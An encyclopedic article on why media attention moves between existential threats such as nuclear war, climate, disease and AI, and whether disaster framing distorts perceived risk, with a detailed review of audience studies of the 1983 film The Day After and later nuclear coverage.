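# Media coverage of existential threats: why one replaces another, and whether disaster framing distorts the public's sense of risk

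## How media attention and perceived risk are studied

Since 1945 newspapers, broadcasters and film studios have presented a series of dangers as possible ends of civilisation, beginning with nuclear war. AIDS, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemic influenza, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) followed, some more than once. An existential threat here is any danger that the media present as able to end or cripple civilisation, whether or not experts think it could. Political scientists, communication researchers and psychologists have asked why one such threat replaces another in the news. They have also asked whether disaster framing, which presents a hazard through its worst outcome, with vivid loss and urgency, misleads people about the size of the danger.

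### Counting the word "apocalypse"

A simple way to trace how one threat replaces another is to count words. In *How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea* (The Conversation, 2024), political scientist Erik Bleich and classicist Christopher Star did this for The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. They collected every article from 1980 through 2023 that contained "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" and filtered out those about religion or entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

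Nuclear war was the threat that articles most often linked to the apocalypse until the end of the Cold War. By the 1990s, climate change and disease had both overtaken it and were roughly level with each other. Climate change then moved clearly ahead in the 2000s and further ahead in the 2010s. COVID-19 broke this pattern. The first four years of the 2020s produced almost three times as many articles linking disease to the apocalypse as the whole of the previous decade, or around seven times as many per year. AI was practically absent until 2015. In 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war for the first time, though this does not put it ahead of climate change or disease. *Apocalypse Now?* (Bleich and Star, 2025) republished the figures and kept 2023 as the final year.

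Bleich and Star looked for four threats, so their figures don't cover asteroids or supervolcanoes, which have also been the subject of films and front-page stories. They also filtered out entertainment, although films and television depict many of the same dangers. An article about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that as many as 100 million Americans watched, would not count. They excluded religion too, which is a large part of how Americans think about the end of the world. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of respondents believed they were "living in the end times".

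The count also records how often a word appears, which is a poor measure of belief. An article in which a scientist dismisses talk of a climate apocalypse adds one to the total, just as a warning does. Writers' habits may also change. Norwegian SciTech News' *Increase in media coverage of crises* (2024) reports a similar finding by the media researcher Geiß, who identified more than 1,000 crisis events that had led to major news waves. Crises had become somewhat more frequent over time and more clustered, but the use of crisis rhetoric had grown much faster. A rise in the use of "apocalypse" could likewise come from more fear or from looser language.

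Surveys measure belief more directly. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* describes a survey led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, in which about a third of 1,409 religiously diverse Americans agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. But the results depend a good deal on the question. In the Pew survey, only 10% said Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime, although almost four times as many said they were living in the end times.

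Bleich and Star nevertheless treat their count as an indicator of public concern. They acknowledge that this assumes the media reflect public opinion even more than they direct it, as the political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka have argued. If so, the wording of newspapers follows the fears of their readers. Wlezien and Soroka worked mainly on opinion about policy, though they think the result holds more widely. The count does not measure how dangerous each threat is. Bleich and Star point to the scientists who set the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of humanity's closeness to catastrophe. Those scientists concentrate first on nuclear weapons, followed by climate, biological threats and AI.

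### How issues gain and lose attention

A word count can document that climate displaced nuclear war without offering any reason for it. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, proposed a general one. Downs, an American economist, thought that public alarm about most domestic "crises" had less to do with changes in real conditions than with a regular course of rising interest followed by boredom. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

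1. *Pre-problem.* A bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but most people pay it no attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are by the time the public takes an interest. Downs's examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make people suddenly aware of the problem. They are frightened by it and at the same time confident that society can solve it soon.
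3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* People gradually learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and some sacrifice from large groups, often including themselves. Much smog comes from cars, for instance, and millions of people want to go on driving.
4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and put it out of their minds, and others are bored. By then a different issue is usually entering its second stage, with the advantage of being new.
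5. *Post-problem.* The issue stays in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals. Programmes and agencies that date from the burst of attention carry on. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the 1960s "War on Poverty", still existed when poverty had faded as a central public issue.

Downs argues that one issue replaces another in the fourth stage, after the old issue has already begun to lose attention for reasons unrelated to the new one. In the fifth stage, attention to the old issue doesn't fall back to its original level, and on average it stays higher than attention to problems the public never discovered.

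Downs did not expect every problem to follow this course. Those that do tend to have three features. Only a minority of people suffer from the problem, usually under 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause it bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. The problem also has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them, as happened when riots stopped appearing on the nightly news. Existential threats fit this description unevenly. Almost nobody suffers from a nuclear war or an asteroid impact until it happens, but then almost everybody would, and both threats are exciting. Climate change comes closer, since the fuels that cause it also heat homes and move goods. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, noted that Downs relied on his own perception of the ecology issue rather than on measurements of attention, and then tested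 the idea themselves.

The cycle describes public interest over time. Agenda setting is a narrower idea, the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. Researchers call an issue's presence in people's minds at a given time its salience, and they claim that salience in the news passes to the public. People pick up cues from headline size, front-page placement and the length of television reports, repeated day after day.

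In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, Maxwell McCombs explains how researchers compare media coverage with public concern. They rank issues by how much coverage each receives over some weeks or months to measure the media agenda. To measure the public agenda, they usually use opinion polls. Gallup has for decades asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, and researchers rank issues by how many people name each one. They then correlate the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the order is the same in both, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. McCombs and Donald Shaw conducted the first such study during the 1968 presidential election, when they questioned 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The issues these voters named closely matched the previous month's coverage in the newspapers, news magazines and television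 news available to them. McCombs reports that the vast majority of later comparisons give correlations of +0.50 or better.

The same approach extends to the aspects of a single issue. In Japan, researchers compared how newspapers presented eight aspects of global environmental problems with how Tokyo residents thought about them, and found a correlation of +0.78. Disaster framing of existential threats would operate at this second level, because a newspaper can cover climate change through coastal flooding, energy prices or the collapse of civilisation.

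News coverage influences people's priorities more when they have a high "need for orientation," as McCombs calls it. The need is high when a topic seems relevant to people and they feel uncertain about it. In one set of results, the correlation between newspaper coverage and people's priorities rose from +0.29 among those with a low need to +0.68 among those with a high one. Even enormous coverage may not influence people who judge a story irrelevant. McCombs's example is the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, which most Americans declined to use in judging the president's performance.

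The Gallup question measures importance, not likelihood. Someone who thinks nuclear war is very improbable may still name it as the country's most important problem because the stakes are so high.

A third framework deals specifically with danger. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed it in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor provoke a massive public reaction. Social amplification is the process by which media, institutions and conversation enlarge or shrink the public response to a hazard relative to its technical assessment. The metaphor comes from communications theory, in which each transmitter strengthens some signals, weakens others and sends on a changed message.

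Kasperson and colleagues divide the process into two stages. In the first, information about a hazard travels from scientists and public agencies through journalists, activists and friends, each of whom filters it. How much the information amplifies concern depends on its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it carries, such as a mushroom cloud for nuclear energy. Volume may matter even when the coverage is accurate and balanced, because repeated stories keep attention on one danger and remind people of earlier accidents.

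In the second stage, people and institutions interpret the information and respond. They rely on mental shortcuts, their own values, and cues from the groups they belong to. Some come to avoid places or technologies with a bad reputation. These responses lead to lost sales, new regulations or political protest, and the effects may spread to companies and industries that had no part in the original event. Kasperson and colleagues compare this to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

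Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In the first stage, there were reports that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and throw radioactive material into the air. The second stage brought stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world. Yet the radiation that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone. In a smaller example, Switzerland ordered the burning of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. Worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, including consumption of cheese made by French rivals who had at first welcomed the news.

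Amplification has a reverse, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt were significant, well-documented hazards that attracted relatively little public interest at the time. People need some attenuation, since nobody could get through a day while attending to every risk, but it can also leave them poorly protected.

Amplification often starts with a signal event, one that people take as a warning of wider danger. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause far more alarm if people conclude that nobody has the technology under control and that worse could follow.

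### How people judge a danger

The contrast between the train and the reactor draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who co-wrote the 1988 paper. Slovic and others asked people to rate many hazards on scales such as how controllable, familiar and deadly each one was. In *Science* in 1987, Slovic reported that the ratings fell largely along two dimensions. One is dread, which is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. Hazards that score high on dread tend to seem riskier to the public, however many people they have killed. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions, while bicycles score low on both even though cyclists die every year.

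Radiation is the standard example of how this connects to amplification. Kasperson (2012) argues in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that events people dread or poorly understand have a high potential for ripple effects far from the original accident, and that distrust of the institutions in charge plays an important part in enlarging those effects. People dread most existential threats almost by definition, so the threats differ more in how familiar they are. By the 1980s, for example, nuclear weapons had been in the news for almost four decades, while AIDS was new.

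Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability by how easily instances or associations come to mind. Unlike dread, which concerns the kind of hazard, the heuristic concerns memory and applies to dull subjects as readily as to frightening ones. It usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

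In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common as the third letter, and a typical text contains twice as many words with K third as with K first. But people find it much easier to think of words by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 judged the first position more likely for most of the letters, and the median estimate for each letter was that it appeared first twice as often as third. Offering payment for accuracy in another version of the study made no difference.

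Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people have no past cases to count, as with nuclear war, they judge an event's probability by trying to construct a scenario that leads from the present to the event. If a compelling scenario comes to mind easily, the event seems probable. They remarked that many readers must have felt an accidental thermonuclear war to be more likely after seeing a film that portrayed one vividly. They based this remark on readers' own experience, not an experiment, but later researchers have tested how coverage affects people's estimates.

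Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living and working on flood plains. These people seemed to worry only about losses up to those caused by the largest floods they had recently known, and they had trouble imagining a flood unlike any that had already happened. An unprecedented catastrophe might therefore seem less likely than it is until a film or news story helps people imagine it.

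### Four quantities that "distortion" can confuse

Critics often accuse frightening coverage of distorting the public's sense of risk. The accusation may concern any of four quantities. The first is the amount of coverage, which researchers measure in articles, minutes or mentions of a word. The second is judged frequency or probability, meaning how often people think an event happens or, if it has never happened, how likely they think it is. The third is worry, which can be high for an event people consider remote or low for one they consider almost certain. The fourth is the estimated size of the threat, meaning how likely and how harmful it is by the best available assessment.

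For some hazards, such as smoking, analysts can count deaths, which gives them a nearly fixed standard for checking media attention and perceived risk. Technical risk assessment usually multiplies the probability of an event by the size of its consequences, so a one-in-ten chance of 20,000 deaths equals a certainty of 2,000. Kasperson and colleagues object that this leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as whether they chose the risk and whether it could kill everyone at once. They reject the division between a "true" risk and a socially "distorted" one. They also point out that public mood can influence risk assessment. In 1984, when people were intensely concerned about chemicals in food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency studied the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, though it knew that leaded petrol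 was another significant source.

The difficulty is greater for existential threats, because most of the events have never occurred. Tversky and Kahneman called the "true" probabilities of unique events elusive because nobody can assess them objectively, but they thought one could still tell whether a given way of judging would raise or lower an estimate. In practice, the fourth quantity is often a range or a disagreement among experts.

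An invented example shows how much the four can diverge. Suppose a popular film depicts a solar storm destroying a country's electricity grid, and researchers have figures for the year before its release and the year after.

| Quantity | Measure | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Newspaper articles about solar storms | 40 | 400 |
| Judged probability | Median public estimate of a grid-destroying storm within ten years | 2% | 2% |
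| Worry | Share of people "very worried" about one | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated size | Engineers' estimate of the same probability | 10% | 10% |

Coverage has risen tenfold and worry has tripled, while the hazard has stayed the same. A critic could fairly say that newspapers are responding to a film rather than to any change in the sun. But the public still puts the chance of a storm at a fifth of the engineers' 10%, as it did before the film came out. People in this country therefore underestimate the danger, though anyone who had only the newspaper count would probably have guessed that they overestimate it. It is harder to say whether 30% is too many people to be very worried, because no calculation can turn a probability into the right amount of worry.

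## Nuclear war on television and in the news

Public attention to nuclear war has risen and fallen several times since 1945. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The broadcast gave researchers an unusually good chance to study how one frightening program affects its audience, and several teams questioned people before and after it.

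### Waves of attention before 1983

The first coverage of the atomic bomb played down its effects. Drollette (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* how officials of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, co-opted the press, presented atomic power as benevolent and minimised the human toll of the bombings. Officials continued to discourage alarm after the war. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’*, quotes David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complaining in 1947 that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would get the country nowhere.

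Attention to nuclear war then followed events. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews more than 50 studies carried out since 1945. Researchers surveyed the public most often after the first Soviet atomic test, the creation of the hydrogen bomb, the Cuban missile crisis and the main arms treaties, and again in the early 1980s. The number of surveys rose and fell with the number of magazine articles. Film-makers also responded to events. *Thirteen films that are essential to understanding the nuclear age* (Wellerstein, 2026) begins with *Godzilla* (1954), which drew partly on an American bomb test that year whose fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and led to a boycott of tuna in Japan.

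Public concern could fade within months of a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis on 28 October 1962. According to the survey compilation *Poll Trends*, public concern over Cuba was 31% just afterwards and stayed above 20% through March 1963, but fell soon after that.

The wave of the early 1980s built over several years. President Ronald Reagan raised military spending, called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and planned to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany. In September 1983 the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner. Some officials tried to reassure people they could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defence, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that with enough shovels "everyone is going to make it". Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters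 of Americans expected nuclear war within a few years. By 1982 as many as eight in ten supported a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their arsenals, although about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would comply.

Fiske found that people's beliefs changed much less than their attention did. In the early 1950s the average American put the chance of another world war, which most people expected to be nuclear, at about 50/50. Three decades later, respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war within their lifetimes at one-third, and respondents in Chicago put it at one-half. The main change was that more people rated their own chances of survival as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the 1980s.

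As Fiske points out, these people in effect put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters that they favoured a freeze. They also imagined the war rather abstractly, picturing ruined cities more than injured people.

The poll from late 1981 is hard to reconcile with Fiske's conclusion that the average person thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within the next ten years. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. The pollsters may also have caught a short-lived peak in expectations of war.

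### Nuclear winter

In the autumn of 1983 Americans learned that a nuclear war could also kill them through nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, traces the idea to 1971, when the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars during a planet-wide dust storm. The dusty atmosphere was warmer than usual, but the ground was much colder, and the astronomer Carl Sagan inferred that the dust was keeping sunlight from the surface. Sagan and several colleagues went on to study large volcanic eruptions, which can cause a volcanic winter in a similar way, and the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs. In 1981 they began to work out whether nuclear explosions could cause similar cooling.

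In 1982 the atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that a nuclear war would set fire to cities, forests, and oil and gas fields, and that the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by a factor of more than a hundred. Earlier researchers had thought mainly about dust. The smoke would probably last for weeks, long enough to ruin much of the harvest in the Northern Hemisphere, and many survivors would then starve.

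Sagan's team, known as TTAPS from its members' initials, projected even worse effects. In its baseline case, a 5,000-megaton war, sunlight fell to a few percent of normal and surface temperatures fell to −25°C, which would kill crops and farm animals. About 30% of the land at northern mid-latitudes could receive a radiation dose above 250 rads. A dose of 400 rads kills most people exposed to it. Sagan warned that people could not escape the effects in a home shelter or by fleeing to New Zealand.

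The team held an informal review meeting in April 1983 and submitted a paper to *Science*, which was due to publish it in December. Before it appeared, Sagan published an illustrated summary on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with 80 million readers by Powell's figure. The next day he presented the theory at a conference in Washington, with Soviet scientists taking part by satellite. A public relations firm, Porter Novelli, promoted the conference and recruited artists to depict the darkened Earth.

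The *Parade* article is a clear example of disaster framing. Sagan told readers that the findings were horrifying and urged them not to retreat into denial. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell notes how small this remedy was compared with the catastrophe described in the rest of the article.

If the calculations were right, nuclear winter would make a nuclear war far more deadly than people had thought, but this gave them no reason to think that a war was more likely. Sagan hoped that both governments would reduce their arsenals once they understood the consequences, making war less likely.

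### *The Day After*

Three weeks later the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*. Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. ABC called its film apolitical and removed a reference to the Pershing missiles. The film-makers did without military help because the Pentagon wanted a script that blamed the Soviet Union for starting the war. But the film was less neutral than ABC suggested. The director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head", and Overpeck found that the writer, Edward Hume, had relied entirely on works that favoured disarmament or stressed the destruction a nuclear war would cause.

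The film follows farmers, doctors, students and airmen around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City. Missiles strike about halfway through, and most of the main characters then die of radiation sickness, burns or violence. It drew the largest audience yet for a television film. It earned a 46 rating and a 62 share, meaning that 46% of American homes with a television were watching it, as were 62% of homes with a set on at the time.

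The audience was tens of millions larger than expected, which Overpeck attributes partly to the controversy beforehand. Freeze campaigners passed around advance copies and handed out kits for viewing parties. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives called the film propaganda and predicted hysteria. The National Education Association issued its first advisory to parents, urging them not to let children watch alone. Freeze campaigners and conservatives both expected viewers to absorb the film's message and act on it.

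Viewers were calmer than that, though some left the room during the attack and some children were upset. The hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls, and one operator in Washington described the reaction as thoughtful rather than panicked. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers. Overpeck reports that the White House switchboard needed a day to count its calls, but Fiske concluded that the White House, Congress and the networks did not receive a flood of calls or letters.

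### What the audience studies measured

The quickest study, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), used random nationwide telephone surveys on the night of the broadcast, before the film began and after it ended. The group, which included William Adams of George Washington University, also examined whether people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services or antinuclear organisations. They found that the film had neither transformed views of armaments or nuclear war nor set off a new antinuclear movement. The one surprising change was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. A George Washington University poll cited by Overpeck, probably the same survey, found support for the freeze unchanged.

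Reagan's gain may be partly due to Secretary of State George Shultz, who appeared on ABC from his home as soon as the film ended. He told viewers that the film showed why nuclear war was unacceptable, and that preventing one had been American policy for decades. People polled by telephone later that evening could have been reacting to Shultz as well as to the film.

The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman ran a panel study, interviewing the same people before and after the film. According to Fiske's summary, people spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the film, especially if they were less educated, had read newspaper articles about it or had discussed it with others. They became more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies, their own survival and the chance of rebuilding the country. Some, especially the less educated, reported more worry. Participants'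 views on arms control and defence spending did not change.

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. In *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), they report "a substantial impact". Nuclear war became more salient. People rated their chances of survival lower, had less desire to survive, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war. Their estimates of the probability of war also changed. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. Many of the other changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched.

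One team found almost no effect and another found considerable effects, but differences in what they asked explain much of the conflict. Schofield and Pavelchak point out that the polls reporting no effect had concentrated on government policy. On policy, the studies agree. Fiske lists more than a dozen reports, including two by Schofield and Pavelchak, that found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. Such an effect was also unlikely, since about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze and the film didn't argue for any particular policy.

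Publicity about a broadcast can also affect people who don't watch it. If coverage in every newspaper makes everyone think more about nuclear war, a researcher who compares viewers with non-viewers will find no difference and may conclude that nothing happened. Only a survey taken before the publicity would reveal the change. Schofield and Pavelchak held their first interviews two weeks before the broadcast, early enough to catch some of the change. The telephone interviewers on the night of the broadcast started after weeks of controversy, when people were probably already thinking more about nuclear war.

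But a change across a whole sample could also have other causes. For instance, the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a survey without an unexposed comparison group can't separate the walkout's effect from the film's. The best evidence that publicity added to the film's effect comes from an experiment Fiske describes, in which the widespread expectation that the film would be upsetting seems to have made it more upsetting.

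Fiske concluded that *The Day After* had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on their sense that they could influence the outcome, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that both had changed. Fiske wrote three years earlier and pooled many studies, several of them of college students, so a modest change in one household sample could easily have been lost in Fiske's summary. The household sample may also have been unusual. Schofield and Pavelchak's summary does not report whether viewers came to think nuclear war more or less likely, and *Time* magazine reported a poll in which people thought it less likely after watching. The film is therefore poor evidence for Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion that a vivid film makes accidental nuclear war seem more probable, although it seems to be the sort of film they had in mind.

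The effects did not last long. Fiske reports that nuclear war stopped being especially salient after several weeks, while the emotional impact lasted at least a couple of weeks. The people who did act mostly telephoned antinuclear groups to ask for information. In February 1987, William Adams found even less effect from *Amerika*, an ABC series about a Soviet occupation whose troops travel under a United Nations flag. Before the series, 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, and afterwards 50% of those he polled again thought so (Ethics and Public Policy Center, 1987).

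### Expectation of war had already peaked

Powell reports that, in surveys from the 1980s, predictions of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time *Parade* and ABC reached their huge audiences. This is evidence against the idea that the media events of 1983 created the public's fear. Powell considers two explanations, that the campaigns failed to convince people or that people had reached a saturation point, and argues that unemployment and the economy strongly affected how Americans responded. A simpler possibility is that ABC and Sagan were responding to a fear that had built up earlier. ABC began planning its film under President Carter, so it can't have been reacting to the 1982 peak, but the freeze movement that did so much to publicise the film was a product of those years.

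Worrying about nuclear war is also different from expecting it. Powell describes research by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman, who analysed surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They distinguished "nuclear concern", worrying often about nuclear war, from "nuclear despair", thinking annihilation likely and humanity unlikely to survive. The two were uncorrelated. Students high in concern tended to be interested in government and willing to take part in politics, while those high in despair tended to be neither. A film that increases worry could therefore have quite different political effects from one that convinces people they are likely to be annihilated.

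### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

Larger claims about the film's influence have persisted despite the studies. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018) credits it with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". The group had campaigned around the broadcast, and the surveys give little support to its claim if "opinion" means views on policy. Another claim is that the film changed Reagan's mind and helped lead to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

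This claim has some basis. Reagan wrote in a memoir that the film "left me greatly depressed". It persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and its effect was stronger because some military staff on both sides thought such a war was winnable.

Overpeck nevertheless finds no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. Reagan concluded that the United States should maintain its deterrent and speed up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield announced eight months before the broadcast. He also continued to insist on deploying the new missiles in Europe. Two days after the broadcast, he said that the film contained nothing people did not already know and that existing policy was the way to prevent a war. The United States and the Soviet Union did not return to arms talks for more than a year.

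Overpeck's reading fits the dates better. The treaty came four years after the film, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The film may still have contributed to a gradual change in Reagan's thinking, which a record of policy decisions would not show. But a memoir is weak evidence for that, since its author already knew about the treaty when writing it.

Reagan's response also resembles that of other viewers. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families, one in favour of a nuclear freeze and the other in favour of deterrence. Both thought the film attacked deterrence. The first family considered it a slap in the face for the complacent, while the second called it psychological warfare. Each came away more convinced of what it already believed.

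### After the Cold War

Bleich and Star's count shows that nuclear war stopped being the threat newspapers most often linked to apocalypse when the Cold War ended. Researchers lost interest too. Lytle and Karl (2020), in *Understanding Americans’ Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior*, found few studies in three decades that had asked people in general terms about the threat of a nuclear attack. They surveyed 2,050 Americans online in spring 2018 and 1,479 that summer, when President Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un had put nuclear weapons back in the news. Both surveys asked people how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to be affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetime.

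The average answers were 43.7 and 44.2, within the range that Fiske had reported for the Cold War. Thirty years of much lower coverage had apparently not lowered the estimate. The first summit between Trump and Kim, which took place between the two surveys and was very widely covered, also made no measurable difference. These averages may be misleading, however, because the most common answer was exactly 50, which people may choose when they have no idea.

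Lytle and Karl also found that, other things being equal, people who got news every day from television, radio, newspapers and the internet gave estimates about 27 points higher than people who used no news. But people who said they followed current events closely gave estimates about 7 points lower than those who hardly followed them. The surveys can't show whether news use or attention to the news caused these differences, since people who already fear an attack may watch more news.

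Age also had a strong effect. The model predicted an estimate of 50 for an 18-year-old and 33 for an 80-year-old. Older people's estimates are lower partly because they have fewer years left in which an attack could happen. Yet older Americans seem to worry more. In a 2017 Pew survey that Lytle and Karl cite, 78% of people aged 50 and over were very concerned about North Korea's nuclear weapons, compared with 42% of those under 30.

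### Italian headlines and the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and put its nuclear forces on high alert three days later. In Italy, Google searches for "nuclear war" peaked on the day of the invasion, had halved by mid-March and were back to about their earlier level by July. *Apocalypse now or later* (Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori, 2024) compares news coverage with individual fears during these months.

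Researchers collected headlines about the war from 22 Italian newspapers during three 15-day periods, and found 921 in March, 355 in May and 127 in July. They then used software to count words associated with eight emotions. Fear words were about twice as common in March as later, and joy words about half as common. The other six emotions, including anger and sadness, did not change significantly.

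The researchers surveyed the same panel at the end of each period, starting with 397 Italians and retaining 383 by July. They asked separately how worried people were about a nuclear world war and how likely they thought one was, using three questions on a seven-point scale for each. Worry fell sharply between March and May and more slowly after that, while perceived likelihood fell at a steady rate. People's general feelings about nuclear war, as opposed to their fear that this conflict would cause one, were strongly negative and barely changed.

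Men and older people changed least. Men started with less worry and lower estimates than women, so they had less room to drop. The paper's abstract describes women as resistant to change, but its results show women's risk perceptions falling faster than men's. Older people started higher than younger people and came down more slowly. Lauriola and colleagues suggest that memories of the Cold War may be part of the reason. The panel had an average age of 28 and came from an online pool of paid volunteers, so it does not represent Italians in general.

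Lauriola and colleagues propose that the amount of coverage affects how probable people think a war is, while its emotional tone affects how much they worry. Their evidence for this division is thin. It rests on the shapes of curves with only three points each, and the shape of the coverage curve depends on whether the decline is measured in percentages or absolute numbers. The number of headlines fell by 61% and then 64%, which looks like a steady decline. In absolute numbers it fell by 566 and then 228, a sharp drop followed by a slower one, which matches the curve for worry at least as well as the curve for probability.

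A bigger problem is that official nuclear threats had also become less intense by May. Newspapers and readers may both have been responding to this, in which case risk perceptions would have fallen even if the coverage had stayed the same. Lauriola and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation. They note that experts considered nuclear escalation remote throughout, which suggests to them that the public's estimates in March were inflated.

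### *A House of Dynamite* and the films of 2026

The best-known recent film about nuclear war is Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, which reached Netflix on 24 October 2025. It follows American officials as a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago. The film drew 22.1 million views in its first three days on Netflix, according to TheWrap (*Kathryn Bigelow’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ Explodes With 22.1 Million Views*).

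As in 1983, officials disputed the film. A character says that American missile defences, which cost $50 billion, have only about a 50% chance of stopping an incoming warhead. In an internal memo described in TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*, the Pentagon countered that the interceptors had "displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Both figures could be roughly right, because stopping a warhead is easier in a planned test than in a surprise attack. Nuclear experts in Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)* (2025) were divided about the film as a whole but doubted its premise of an attack out of nowhere.

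Journalists also gave conflicting impressions of the public mood. Michigan Public reported that very few Americans think about nuclear war these days. A PBS presenter said in *Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' sparks discussion about nuclear threats* that the film had "clearly tapped into anxiety over nuclear confrontation". Both could be true, since Americans in the 1980s reported fear when researchers asked about nuclear war but otherwise seldom thought about it. Neither report cited polling to support its claim.

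In July 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock then stood at 85 seconds to midnight, published an issue on films about the end of the world. *Introduction* (Drollette, 2026) says the essays consider, among other questions, whether such films have raised public awareness and inspired activism. In one essay, Wellerstein argues that nuclear films reflect the anxieties of their time and shape how people discuss them. An announcement for a related event, *End Credits* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), credits *A House of Dynamite* with causing "dinner table debates around the world".

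No research team appears to have tested this with surveys before and after the release of *A House of Dynamite*, as several did for *The Day After*. Such surveys would be harder to do now. In 1983, researchers could telephone people an hour before the broadcast and an hour after it, but *A House of Dynamite* had a limited cinema run before it reached Netflix, where subscribers could watch it whenever they liked. Netflix also calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the length of the film, so the worldwide figure of 22.1 million views is not a count of people.

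## AIDS in the news

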